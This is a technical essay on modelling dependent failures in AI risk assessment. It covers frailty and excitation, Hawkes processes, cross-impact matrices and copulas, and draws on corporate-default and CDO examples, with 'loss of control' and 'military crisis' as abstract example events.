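Cutting the duration from a year to a month makes an overlap about a tenth as likely, but it reduces the expected time with both failures present by a factor of more than 100, because the remaining overlaps are also much shorter. That expected time matters if the danger accumulates for as long as both failures last. If the danger instead comes when the second failure begins, for example because an uncontrolled system triggers a false alarm on the first day of a crisis, only the number of overlaps matters. The five-state model assumes that the danger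 accumulates, so a modeller who expects it to come when the second failure begins would need to add a one-off chance of catastrophe on entering the state with both failures.

Failures can also affect each other's recovery times, a dependence that wouldn't show up in counts of failures. Suppose each failure normally lasts a year, but takes five years to fix while the other is also present, perhaps because officials can't handle two emergencies at once. The average overlap then lasts 2.5 years instead of six months. This makes each overlap about five times as dangerous, even though neither failure is more frequent and the pair is no more dangerous in any given week of overlap.

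### Excitation and shared frailty

When one failure raises the rate of another, statisticians call this excitation. But two failures can also cluster because a common cause, like the arms race in the previous section, raises both rates. If that cause is unmeasured, it is called a shared frailty.

Suppose there is a 41% chance that AI developers face intense competitive pressure throughout the next ten years. Under that pressure, failures A and B each occur at a rate of 8.2% a year, and neither affects the other's rate. Without it, neither failure occurs. The probability that both failures occur within ten years is 12.8%, that exactly one occurs is 20.2%, and that neither occurs is 67.0%. The model in which the first failure multiplies the other's rate by five gives the same three probabilities.

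The two models also look alike as events unfold to an observer who can't see the pressure. In both, the observer should expect crises more often after a loss of control. The loss of control makes a crisis more likely in the excitation model, but in the frailty model it is only evidence that developers are under pressure. In the frailty model, the observer's estimate of the crisis rate jumps from about 3.4% a year to 8.2%, although the true rate was already 8.2% before the loss of control.

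As with the two Bayesian networks described earlier, the value of an intervention depends on which model is correct. Preventing every loss of control would cut the ten-year chance of a crisis from 22.9% to 18.1% under the excitation model, but leave it at 22.9% under the frailty model.

The timing of first failures can help show which model is right. Under excitation, the chance of a first failure stays at 4% a year however many quiet years have passed. Under frailty, quiet years are evidence that there is little pressure, and after ten of them the probability of pressure falls from 41% to 12%. A researcher with hundreds of comparable histories could therefore check whether first failures tend to come early. This evidence is weaker if the pressure rises and falls, since a burst of failures could then reflect a few bad years. There is also only one history of advanced AI to examine.

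### What corporate defaults show

Economists have spent years trying to separate the two explanations for clusters of corporate defaults, where they have much better data. The clusters occur partly because recessions hurt all companies. In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues tested whether conditions that analysts could observe fully explained the clusters in the United States between 1979 and 2004. They found some evidence of additional clustering, which could be due to contagion, finance's usual term for excitation, or to frailty.

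Contagion and frailty can look very similar. In an example of contagion, the 2005 bankruptcy of the car-parts maker Delphi contributed to the near-bankruptcy of its main customer, General Motors, according to *Financial Mathematics ’08* (2009). When Enron and WorldCom defaulted, they may have revealed faulty accounting that other firms were also using. This is frailty, because those firms would have been in trouble anyway.

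*Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2008) estimated the hidden factor from data on 2,793 US companies, 496 of which defaulted. The average default rate changed by a factor of roughly two or more between the hidden factor's lowest and highest points. Leaving the factor out made the estimated probability of extreme losses about ten times too low on the paper's test portfolios. For 1,813 firms active at the start of 1998, the model with the hidden factor put the 95th percentile for defaults over the next five years at 216 and the 99th at 265. The actual number was 195, which was high but not extreme under that model. Without the hidden factor, the model would have assigned almost no probability to so many defaults.

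Giesecke and Azizpour then fitted a model that included both frailty and contagion to US defaults from 1970 to 2006. *Financial Mathematics ’08* reports that the two contributed about equally to the tendency of one default to be followed by others. *Exploring the sources of default clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) still found strong evidence of contagion after allowing for observed and hidden common factors.

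Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, had reached a very different conclusion using data similar to those of Das and colleagues. More than half of defaults came around the 1st and 15th of the month, presumably because interest on many bonds falls due on those dates. When Kramer and Löffler allowed for this pattern and estimated each month's default rates using only information available beforehand, most of the tests no longer showed unexplained clustering.

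Their result doesn't rule out contagion, and the 2018 paper is a serious argument for it. But an ordinary payment calendar contributed to the apparent clustering, even in a dataset with hundreds of defaults. Schwenkler says in *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty* that the choice of model also affects forecasts, because models without frailty tend to understate credit risk and models without contagion between firms produce forecasts that are too spread out.

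### Hawkes processes

In the five-state model, a failure affects the other's rate for as long as it lasts. A Hawkes process is better suited to events that happen repeatedly and have effects that fade, such as cyberattacks. The rate at time t is

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + \sum_{T_i < t} \alpha e^{-\beta (t - T_i)}$$

where λ₀ is the background rate and the T's are the times of past events. Each event raises the rate by α, and the increase dies away at speed β. One event directly triggers α/β others on average, a number called the branching ratio, and each of those can trigger more. If the branching ratio is below 1, the long-run rate is the background rate divided by one minus the branching ratio.

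*Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) simulates a process with a background rate of λ₀ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 2. Its branching ratio is 0.5, so half of all events are triggered by earlier ones, and the long-run rate is 1, twice the background rate. At a branching ratio of 0.8, the long-run rate would be five times the background rate.

The same review simulates events that inhibit each other. Each event lowers the rate by 1 instead of raising it, and the rate can't go below zero. After an isolated event, the rate drops to zero, stays there for about 0.35 time units and then climbs back towards 0.5. This is a reasonable first model of a protective response in which everyone is careful for a while after an accident and then gradually relaxes. The earlier calculation, in which precautions permanently halve the other failure's rate, uses a more optimistic assumption about how long people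 stay careful.

When a model includes several types of event, each type can affect every other differently, and one type's effect on another needn't match the reverse effect. In *Modeling Financial Contagion Using Mutually Exciting Jump Processes*, Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Laeven (2010) found that sudden moves in the US stock market quickly showed up in most other markets, but they found much weaker evidence of transmission in the other direction. A similar model for AI would estimate the effect of losses of control on crises separately from the effect of crises on losses of control.

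Researchers also use Hawkes processes to model cyber incidents, which are closer to AI risks. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites work showing that Hawkes processes describe data breaches more realistically than Poisson models, in which past breaches have no effect on the rate. But attacks can also cluster because many attackers exploit the same newly discovered vulnerability. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) therefore adds a separate term for attacks prompted by vulnerabilities rather than by earlier attacks. This works because researchers can date the publication of a vulnerability, which they cannot do for a shared cause such as competitive pressure on AI developers.

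### Applications to AI incidents

There appears to be no published Hawkes model of AI incidents. The closest work is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which fits a model with six hidden states to 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The states are levels of risk, such as a baseline or an extreme spike, inferred from monthly incident rates. The model doesn't represent one incident causing another.

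The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. California requires companies testing self-driving vehicles to report collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could check the results against official records. According to the conference abstract of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, phases inferred from the database alone matched the official data hardly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Abraham and colleagues conclude that such statistical models are inadequate by themselves and propose that experts make the final judgement.

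Fitting a Hawkes model to the same database would be even harder, because the model depends on the exact order and spacing of events, and the average vehicle incident took 170 days to be reported. The 75 incidents also produced 565 media reports, so an analyst who counted reports instead of incidents would mistake repeated coverage of the same crash for strong "excitation".

Growth in the use of AI would also distort the model's estimates. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) counts 12.0 incidents a month in the OECD's database before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 95.9 a month afterwards. The paper calls this a 4.6-fold increase, but its own figures give a factor of about eight. More people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it, so incidents and reports would have risen even if no incident had caused another. A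 Hawkes model with a constant background rate would attribute much of that rise to incidents triggering each other.

Anyone who wanted to estimate a branching ratio for car crashes could sensibly start with Abraham and colleagues' corrections for miles driven, media attention and reporting delays. Mandatory collision reports would be better data than news stories. But the estimate would be almost no help in judging whether losing control of an AI system makes a military crisis more likely.

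## Cross-impact matrices

Forecasters who have no records to learn from can ask experts how one event would change the chance of another. They call the table of these effects a cross-impact matrix. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes how Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer turned this idea into a promotional game for Kaiser Aluminum in the mid-1960s. Each card showed a possible future event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely. In 1968, Gordon and Hayward published a computer version that played through the events many times and counted how often each one happened.

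### Filling in a matrix for three failures

The running example has two failures, a loss of control (A) and a military crisis (B), each with a 20% chance. Suppose we add a third, terrorists obtaining a dangerous AI model (C), with a 10% chance. Suppose also that an expert thinks A would raise the chance of B to 50%.

This judgement determines two others. The two failures happen together 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time, which is half of all crises, so the chance of A given B is also 50%. The chance of a crisis if developers keep control is 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5%, as in the event tree.

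Now suppose the expert also says that a loss of control (A) would raise the chance of C to 60%. This is impossible, because A and C would then happen together 12% of the time, while C happens only 10% of the time. The chance of C given A can be at most 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 50%.

For any two events i and j, the bounds are

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{P(i)+P(j)-1}{P(j)}\right) \le P(i \mid j) \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(i)}{P(j)}\right)$$

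The lower bound is above zero only if the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so for unlikely failures only the upper bound constrains the conditional probability. In Gordon's example, one event has a 50% chance and the other 60%, so both must happen in at least 10 of every 100 possible futures. The chance of the first given the second must therefore be between 17% and 83%.

Suppose the expert lowers the 60% to 25% and gives the same figure for the effect of a crisis on C. The matrix is then complete:

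| If this happens | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known (initial probability) | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| A, loss of control | – | 50% | 25% |
| B, military crisis | 50% | – | 25% |
| C, terrorists obtain a model | 50% | 50% | – |

The expert supplied only three of the six conditional probabilities, and the other three followed from them. Forecasters have often asked for all of them anyway. A matrix of ten events has 90 conditional probabilities, and a matrix of 40 events has 1,560. Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high".

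### Running the simulation

The program needs a rule for combining effects when several events happen. Multiplying the probability by a factor for each event doesn't work, because two events that each made a crisis 2.5 times as likely would raise its chance from 20% to 125%. Gordon and Hayward's original formula avoided this by changing a probability P to P + sP(1 − P), where s lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the direction, strength and timing of the effect. But with this formula, one event can raise a 20% chance to 36% at most, which is too little for the crisis in our example. The original program also didn't adjust probabilities when an event failed to happen.

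Later versions use odds, which can grow without limit while the probability stays below 100%. A loss of control raises the odds of a crisis from 0.25 to 1, so it multiplies them by 4. If developers keep control, the odds fall to 0.143, a multiplier of 0.57. For C, the multipliers are 3 if either of the other failures happens and 0.6 if it doesn't. The simulation then runs as follows:

1. Pick an undecided event at random.
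2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the event's current probability, the event happens.
3. Multiply the odds of each undecided event by the multiplier for what has just happened or failed to happen.
4. Continue until every event is decided, which completes one play.
5. Repeat many times. The share of plays in which an event happens is its new probability.

In one play, the program might pick loss of control first and draw 0.13, which is below its probability of 0.2, so loss of control occurs. The chance of a crisis rises to 50% and the chance of C to 25%. If the program picks the crisis next and draws 0.71, there is no crisis, and the odds of C fall from 0.33 to 0.2, which is a probability of 17%. The final draw is 0.40, so C doesn't happen either.

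Over many plays, the new probabilities come to 20.1%, 20.1% and 10.3%, almost the same as the initial ones. They should stay close if the initial figures already allow for the other failures. In that case, Gordon treats any larger difference as a sign that the judgements are inconsistent or that combinations of three or more events matter.

Suppose the experts instead estimated each event in isolation, giving A and B each a 20% chance without the other, and that each event would raise the other's chance to 50%. The simulation then gives each a 23% chance, and the increase is a real effect of the connection between them. The bounds don't apply to isolated estimates. An analyst therefore has to know which kind of estimate the experts gave, as with the published estimates of AI catastrophe discussed earlier.

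### Causes and conditional probabilities

Gordon's worked example, about the chemical industry, has a more awkward problem. If computers take over much of chemical research, the chance of declining returns on conventional research falls from 20% to 5%. If returns decline, the chance that computers take over rises from 25% to 50%. Both make sense as causal claims, because computers could make research more productive and disappointing results could push companies towards computers.

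As conditional probabilities, the two claims contradict each other. The first implies a 1.25% chance that both events happen, and the second implies 10%. Both numbers are within the bounds, so checking each one separately doesn't reveal the conflict. An analyst also has to check that P(i | j) × P(j) equals P(j | i) × P(i).

Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, avoid this conflict by asking how many times more likely one event is when another is known to occur. This ratio is the same in both directions, whatever the reason for the connection, and is 2.5 for every pair in the three-failure matrix. It records dependence cleanly, but it can't show whether preventing a loss of control would prevent any crises.

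The random order of events is a problem when an analyst wants to test how one event affects another. To test the effect of computer research, Gordon set its probability to 100% and ran the matrix again. The chance of declining returns fell to 13%, although the matrix gives a conditional probability of 5%. All his test results are within about a percentage point of halfway between the initial and conditional probabilities, probably because the program decides the affected event first in half the plays, before the cause can have any effect.

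In our example, making a loss of control certain would similarly raise the chance of a crisis to about 35% instead of 50%. Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program decided necessary predecessors first, which is right when the order is known. But if crises can also cause losses of control, no single order is right, and the models with changing rates from the previous section are a better choice.

### SMIC

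*Prospective des systèmes* (Duperrin and Godet, 1974) presented SMIC, a method that deals with contradictions in experts' probability estimates by changing the estimates. *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016) describes SMIC as starting with three kinds of estimate: the initial probability of each event, its probability if another event happens, and its probability if that other event doesn't happen. An optimization program then looks for consistent probabilities as close as possible to the originals. *Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000* (Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux, 1975) applied the method to the future of nuclear power.

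The same contradiction can have several repairs. The expert who gave a 60% chance of C after a loss of control could have lowered the 60% to 50%, raised the overall chance of C from 10% to 12%, or lowered the chance of a loss of control from 20% to 16.7%. The second repair implies a 12% chance that A and C both happen, and the other two imply 10%. An algorithm can find the smallest change, but the expert might not choose that change after thinking about it. Gordon leaves the choice to the participants and counts what they learn from it among the method's main benefits.

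For estimating total risk, SMIC is more useful than the original method because it gives a probability for every scenario, or combination of events that do and don't happen. Three possible failures give eight scenarios. An analyst who knew the risk of catastrophe in each scenario could multiply it by the scenario's probability and add up the results, as in an event tree.

But conditional probabilities for pairs don't determine the scenario probabilities. The same three-failure matrix is consistent with all three failures coinciding 5% of the time or never. If they never coincide, C always occurs with exactly one of the other failures. If they coincide 5% of the time, half the occurrences of C are with both other failures and half are with neither. The odds simulation puts the triple failure at 4.3%, but only because of its rule for combining odds. According to Panula-Ontto, Godet acknowledged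 that SMIC's problem has several solutions and that the choice among them is somewhat arbitrary.

This matters if the triple failure is especially dangerous. In the earlier three-safeguard example, the risk of catastrophe was 40% if all three failed and 1% otherwise. With this matrix, the total risk could be anywhere from 1% to about 3%. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, proposed bounds on the joint occurrence of several events as a possible replacement for simulation. Here, a range would reflect the uncertainty better than the single figure of 4.3%.

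### Cross-impact balances

In cross-impact balances, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, experts list the possible states of each factor. Instead of estimating probabilities, they score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors, for example from −3 to +3. A scenario assigns one state to each factor. To test it, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state receives from the other factors' assigned states. The scenario is self-consistent if every factor's assigned state has the highest total of that factor's possible states, or ties for it.

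Suppose experts judge that a loss of control over AI and an international crisis promote each other, and that peace and continued control also promote each other. Two scenarios are then self-consistent, one with both failures and one with neither. The method rejects a loss of control while relations are calm, because the scores favour a crisis. It also rejects a crisis with control intact, because the scores favour a loss of control.

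This shows how two failures could reinforce each other, a feedback loop that would cause difficulty in a standard Bayesian network but doesn't here. The method is also good for finding combinations that nobody had thought of when there are many factors. But a scenario that isn't self-consistent can still happen. In the running example with J = 0.1, exactly one failure occurs 20% of the time, twice as often as both. A study that kept only the self-consistent scenarios would leave out those cases, and the scores wouldn't give the 10% probability of a double failure.

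Roponen and Salo consider methods of this type easy to use and well suited to exploration, but point out that without probabilities they can't feed into probabilistic risk analysis. An assessor could use cross-impact balances to choose which combinations to study and another method to estimate the risk.

### Why the matrix doesn't reveal superadditive risk

The entries in a cross-impact matrix describe dependence, not interaction. In the running example, the entries for A and B are the same whether the double failure has a 40% or a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

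Adding the catastrophe to the matrix as another event doesn't fix this. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% with each failure alone and 10% with both, so the risks simply add and the interaction contrast is zero. With J = 0.1, the initial probability of catastrophe is 2%, and it rises to 7.5% given either failure. These entries are correct. But each failure multiplies the odds of catastrophe by almost 4, so if the simulation resolves the catastrophe last, it gives a risk of 24% when both failures have happened. The implied contrast is about 0.2 instead of zero.

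Part of the error comes from multiplying odds, which makes small risks superadditive, as in the logistic models discussed earlier. The simulation also counts some of the harm from crises twice. Half of all losses of control come with a crisis, so the 7.5% already includes some of that harm before the simulation multiplies by the crisis effect.

If the risk with both failures is 40%, the same procedure gives 62%. Someone who saw only the simulation's output would conclude that the failures were superadditive in both worlds, when this is true in only one.

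It is better to keep the catastrophe out of the matrix and assess each scenario's danger separately. Roponen and Salo describe an earlier method by Salo and colleagues that does this. It uses experts' ranges for the cross-impacts to limit the possible scenario probabilities, then combines these with the expected consequences of each scenario to get upper and lower bounds on the total risk. Those consequences would include the numbers needed for the interaction contrast.

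Another reason to calculate the probabilities directly is that simulation can miss rare scenarios. A combination with a 0.1% chance has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand simulated plays, even if it is the most harmful one. However, the number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of factors. In Roponen and Salo's example, 11 factors with three outcomes each produce 177,147 scenarios. Nobody could judge the danger of each one separately, so an analyst would have to group them or make assumptions about how the risks combine.

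### Published coefficients for AI risks

*Risk Interaction Matrix Model*, an entry in the Longterm Wiki, gives numerical interaction coefficients for pairs of AI risks, such as competitive racing and deceptive alignment. Its formula for the severity of two risks together is

$$S_{ij} = S_i + S_j + I_{ij}\sqrt{S_i S_j}$$

where S is the severity of each risk and I is the coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the combination worse than the sum, so unlike an ordinary cross-impact matrix, this one does try to measure superadditivity.

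The entry attributes one of its matrices to expert elicitation, historical comparisons and simulations, but it doesn't identify the experts or the questions they answered, and it provides no data for recalculating the numbers. Its priorities for future research also include structured expert surveys to estimate the coefficients. The coefficients are therefore best read as illustrations of the format, not as evidence about AI.

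Some of the cited evidence also doesn't support the coefficient it is cited for. For the coefficient between advancing capabilities and cyber risk, the entry cites a rise in the share of hacking tasks that AI systems can complete. That rise is a reason to worry about cyberattacks, but it doesn't measure how much worse two risks are together than apart.

The coefficients are also inconsistent. The stated range is −1 to +2, but several published values are 2.1 or higher. The coefficient for racing and proliferation is +1.3 in one place, while the worked example implies about +0.8. If we treat severity as the risk of catastrophe, the double failure in the running example would need a coefficient of 6. The highest allowed coefficient, 2, would put its risk at 20% instead of 40%, because the formula can at most double the sum of two equally severe risks.

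The entry also presents a matrix of "correlation coefficients" in which positive values are meant to show that risks amplify each other, which confuses dependence with interaction.

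## Copulas and the joint behaviour of extreme outcomes

Failures come in degrees, but the methods so far mostly treat them as either happening or not. A developer might lose control of one customer-service bot for an hour or of a thousand capable agents for a month. A military crisis might be an exchange of angry statements or a nuclear alert. Mild failures are more common than severe ones, so an assessor may have to use how often mild failures coincide to estimate how often severe ones do. Analysts in finance and insurance use copulas for this, and one copula became notorious after the 2008 financial crisis.

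### Sklar's theorem

Let X measure how badly developers lose control of their AI systems in some period, and let Y measure how serious military crises become. Each has its own distribution, F₁(x) or F₂(y), which gives the probability that it stays at or below a given level. The joint distribution F(x, y) gives the probability that X is at most x and Y is at most y. In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution has the form

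$$F(x, y) = C\big(F_1(x),\ F_2(y)\big)$$

The copula, C, is a function that takes two probabilities and returns a joint probability. F₁(x) turns a severity into a rank, so that 0.99 means "worse than 99% of outcomes". The copula therefore describes how the ranks of X and Y are related, and the separate distributions describe how severe each gets. If X and Y are independent, C(u, v) = uv. If they always have the same rank, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v.

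The theorem also works in reverse, so an analyst can combine any two distributions with any copula and get a valid joint distribution. Even perfect knowledge of each risk separately therefore does not determine their joint distribution. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, says that the problem "has no unique solution".

In the running example, we can say that a loss of control (A) happens when X is among its worst 20% of outcomes, and a crisis (B) happens when Y is among its worst 20%. For these two yes-or-no events, the copula determines only the joint probability J. J can be anything from 0 to 20%, depending on the copula, and an event tree can represent J just as well. A copula becomes useful when the assessor also wants to know about the worst 1% or 0.1% of outcomes.

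### Two copulas with the same correlation

The Gaussian copula comes from the bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. It converts each rank into a position on a bell curve and gives the two positions a correlation ρ:

$$C(u, v) = \Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(u),\ \Phi^{-1}(v);\ \rho\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rank into a position on the curve, and Φ₂ is the joint distribution of two normal variables with correlation ρ.

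The Student t copula does the same with the t distribution, which produces extreme values more often. It has a second parameter, the degrees of freedom, and fewer degrees of freedom mean more joint extremes. Demarta and McNeil's *The t Copula and Related Copulas* helps to explain why with a construction that divides two correlated normal variables by the same random number. Occasionally that number is small, and both results then move far from zero, as if a common cause had made them more extreme at once.

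With a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom for the t copula, the chance that both quantities are extreme is:

| Both quantities are in their | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 13 in 10,000 | 29 in 10,000 |
| worst 0.1% | 0.01 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 2.6 in 10,000 |

Under the t copula, a joint outcome in the worst 1% is about twice as likely as under the Gaussian copula, and one in the worst 0.1% is almost five times as likely.

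The coefficient of tail dependence describes what happens as the threshold keeps rising. It is the limit of the chance that one quantity is extreme, given that the other is:

$$\lambda = \lim_{u \to 1} P\big(Y \text{ has rank above } u \mid X \text{ has rank above } u\big) = \lim_{u \to 1} \frac{1 - 2u + C(u, u)}{1 - u}$$

With the Gaussian copula, this chance is 13% for the worst 1% of outcomes and 5% for the worst 0.1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. Tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. With the t copula, the chance is 29% and then 26%, and it levels off at 25%. The documentation for VineCopula, a statistics package, on Quantargo gives the general formula for ν degrees of freedom:

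$$\lambda = 2\,t_{\nu+1}\left(-\sqrt{\nu+1}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\right)$$

where t with the subscript ν + 1 is the cumulative t distribution with that many degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, λ is 0.25. Even at a correlation of zero it is 0.08, so two risks can be uncorrelated and still tend to reach their extremes together.

### Li's model of default correlation

Lenders need joint probabilities because a recession can push many borrowers into default at once. Li, then at the RiskMetrics Group, treated each company's default as the end of a lifetime. He estimated the distribution of each company's survival time from the market prices of its debt, then joined the distributions with a copula. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the idea to actuaries who had used copulas to price pensions for married couples, because the death of one spouse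 can raise the other's risk of dying.

Li illustrated the model with a contract that pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. Each company defaults at a rate of 10% a year. The contract is worth 58 cents if the defaults are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated, because correlation makes it less likely that at least one company defaults. It also makes it more likely that all five do. An insurer covering the first default would therefore underestimate its risk by assuming too much correlation, while an insurer covering a mass default would do so by assuming too little.

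Li's paper described other copulas but used the Gaussian one in its examples because CreditMetrics, J.P. Morgan's widely used credit-risk system, already relied on a Gaussian copula, though not under that name. MacKenzie and Spears add that the Gaussian copula was familiar and easy to simulate. None of these reasons concerns how companies behave in a severe crisis.

Such models were mainly used to evaluate collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The creator of a CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the highest loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. For a given average default rate, the safety of the highest tranche depends on how strongly the defaults are correlated. Rating agencies used Gaussian models to rate the tranches, and investment banks used the models for pricing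 and hedging.

The worst losses came from CDOs whose pools contained mortgage-backed securities. In their companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L*, MacKenzie and Spears put these losses at $34 billion for Citigroup, $33 billion for AIG, $26 billion for Merrill Lynch and $22 billion for UBS.

### Whether the formula caused the losses

In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) called Li's formula instrumental in causing these losses. He argued that people largely ignored warnings about its limits because it had become so entrenched and profitable.

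MacKenzie and Spears, who draw on 114 interviews with people in the credit markets, think Salmon was wrong to focus on Li. The rating agencies mostly used simpler Gaussian models that predated Li's work, and Standard & Poor's didn't adopt a model like his until December 2005. The investment-bank traders who relied on such models had scattered losses of perhaps a billion dollars each, which a large bank can survive.

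They put more blame on three practices of the rating agencies. The agencies had one group rate the mortgage securities and another rate the CDOs built from them, so the second group took the first group's ratings as given. The agencies estimated default rates from a period when house prices rose almost continuously and there was only one fairly mild recession. The agencies also treated a pool of mortgage securities much like a pool of corporate bonds. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan, the same figure it used for two companies in one industry.

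We can compare the size of these errors with a formula that Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, derived for a large pool of similar loans under a Gaussian copula. If each loan defaults with probability p, the chance that more than a fraction x of the pool defaults is

$$P(L > x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(x)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Suppose a tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the pool defaults. The first row below is the baseline, with an invented default rate, and each other row changes one assumption.

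| Copula | Chance that each loan defaults | Correlation | Chance that the tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2% | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| t, four degrees of freedom | 2% | 0.3 | 2.4% |
| Gaussian | 2% | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| Gaussian | 4% | 0.3 | 2.8% |
| Gaussian | 10% | 0.3 | 15% |

Switching to a t copula more than triples the risk. Doubling the correlation or the default rate has about the same effect, and a fivefold error in the default rate distorts the result far more. An agency that had switched to a t copula in 2005 but kept its old mortgage data would still have been badly wrong about the risk.

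The errors in the inputs were also systematic. Two of the people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still get large AAA tranches. The market considers the highest-yielding securities the riskiest, so these programs were in effect searching for risks that the rating models missed. With a better formula, they would have searched for the risks that formula missed.

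The charge that banks ignored warnings is partly right. Khan's *The function that f**ked the world?* quotes Salmon's explanation that the managers who could have stopped the trading didn't understand the arguments between modellers and were making too much money to stop. The modellers understood the problem well. Before the crisis, five of them gave MacKenzie and Spears their opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical. The fifth came closest to defending it, but still said that it "doesn't have fat tails", meaning it tends to underestimate how often extreme events happen.

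The modellers kept using the standard model because everyone else did. If a trader valued a ten-year deal with it, the bank's accountants would let him record the expected profit on the first day, and his bonus depended on that profit. A better model would have made this harder. But the modellers mostly worked in the derivatives departments, and the ruinous CDOs were often built elsewhere in the bank, by people who did little modelling of their own. Listening to the modellers might therefore not have prevented the biggest losses.

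So Salmon's version overstates the formula's role. The Gaussian copula made joint extremes look rarer than other reasonable copulas would have, but the default rates, the correlations and the incentives to exploit both probably mattered more.

### What a correlation from ordinary incidents leaves open

An assessor of AI risk would have much less data for choosing a copula. In the running example with J = 0.1, each failure happens 20% of the time, and when one happens the other has a 50% chance of happening too. Several copulas fit these figures exactly, including a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.61 and a t copula with four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.57. Li's paper describes a third, a mixture in which two quantities share the same rank with some probability and are otherwise independent. It fits the example when that probability is 37.5%.

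The three copulas agree about ordinary failures and disagree about severe ones:

| If one failure is in its | Chance that the other is too, Gaussian | t copula | Li's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| worst 1% | 19% | 33% | 38% |
| worst 0.1% | 10% | 30% | 38% |

An assessor who chose the Gaussian copula because it is familiar would estimate the probability of a joint failure at the 0.1% level to be a third or a quarter of what the other two copulas give. She would have no evidence for choosing it over them, because all three fit her observations.

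More data would help only slowly. In 1,000 months of records (more than 80 years), we would expect both failures to be in their worst 1% in the same month about 1.9 times under the Gaussian copula, 3.3 times under the t copula and 3.8 times under the mixture. An assessor who counted three such months couldn't rule out any of these models.

Traders in CDOs could use market prices to test whether a single correlation described the pool. If it had, the prices of all the tranches would have implied the same correlation. The highest tranche always implied a higher correlation than the middle ones, and during the crisis the price of protecting it sometimes rose so far that no correlation could reproduce it. Prices also reflect how much people dislike a risk, so they aren't clean evidence about probabilities, but they did show that one correlation wasn't enough. AI assessors can't run this test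 because there is no market in the joint failure of AI safeguards and nuclear diplomacy.

Dependence among severe failures could also be *weaker* than ordinary incidents suggest. Reports of small AI incidents may cluster because journalists are paying attention that month, which has little to do with whether a serious loss of control would accompany a war. Governments may also take precautions during a grave crisis that they would skip in a minor one. It would still be unwise to rely on this, since using a Gaussian copula means assuming, without a stated reason, that dependence fades as outcomes become more extreme.

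An assessor should therefore report results under at least two copulas that fit the data equally well. If the conclusion changes, the data are not enough to support it. She should also check where the separate probabilities come from, because the CDO example suggests that errors there can matter more than the copula. AI incident records cover a short period without a catastrophe, much as the mortgage records covered a period of rising house prices. If a regulator approved AI systems based on such a model, developers would have a reason to look for the inputs that give the lowest risk estimate, as the builders of CDOs did.

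### Copulas in AI risk modelling

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review methods for handling dependence and recommend copulas for systemic or cascading risks, such as correlated failures among several AI agents. They describe copulas as modeling dependence without assuming anything about causes, unlike Bayesian networks. For instance, progress in AI might improve both cyberattacks and cyber defences, and a copula could link the two. They also mention a proposal by co-author Elija Perrier to combine copulas with Markov chains, so that risk can build up over a process in which each stage depends on the last.

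Touzet and colleagues list two drawbacks of copulas, which are that they are mathematically advanced and that it can be difficult to choose the right one. The second deserves more emphasis than they give it, because the choice among copulas that all fit the data can change the estimated chance of a severe joint failure by a factor of three or more. When discussing copulas, they don't suggest a particular one for AI risks or any values for its parameters, but they list better methods for dependence and tail risk among their priorities for future research.

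A copula by itself is also an odd way to model cascades. The same copula could describe agents that cause one another to fail and agents that fail because they all run on one flawed model, so an operator couldn't use it to decide whether to separate the agents or replace the model.

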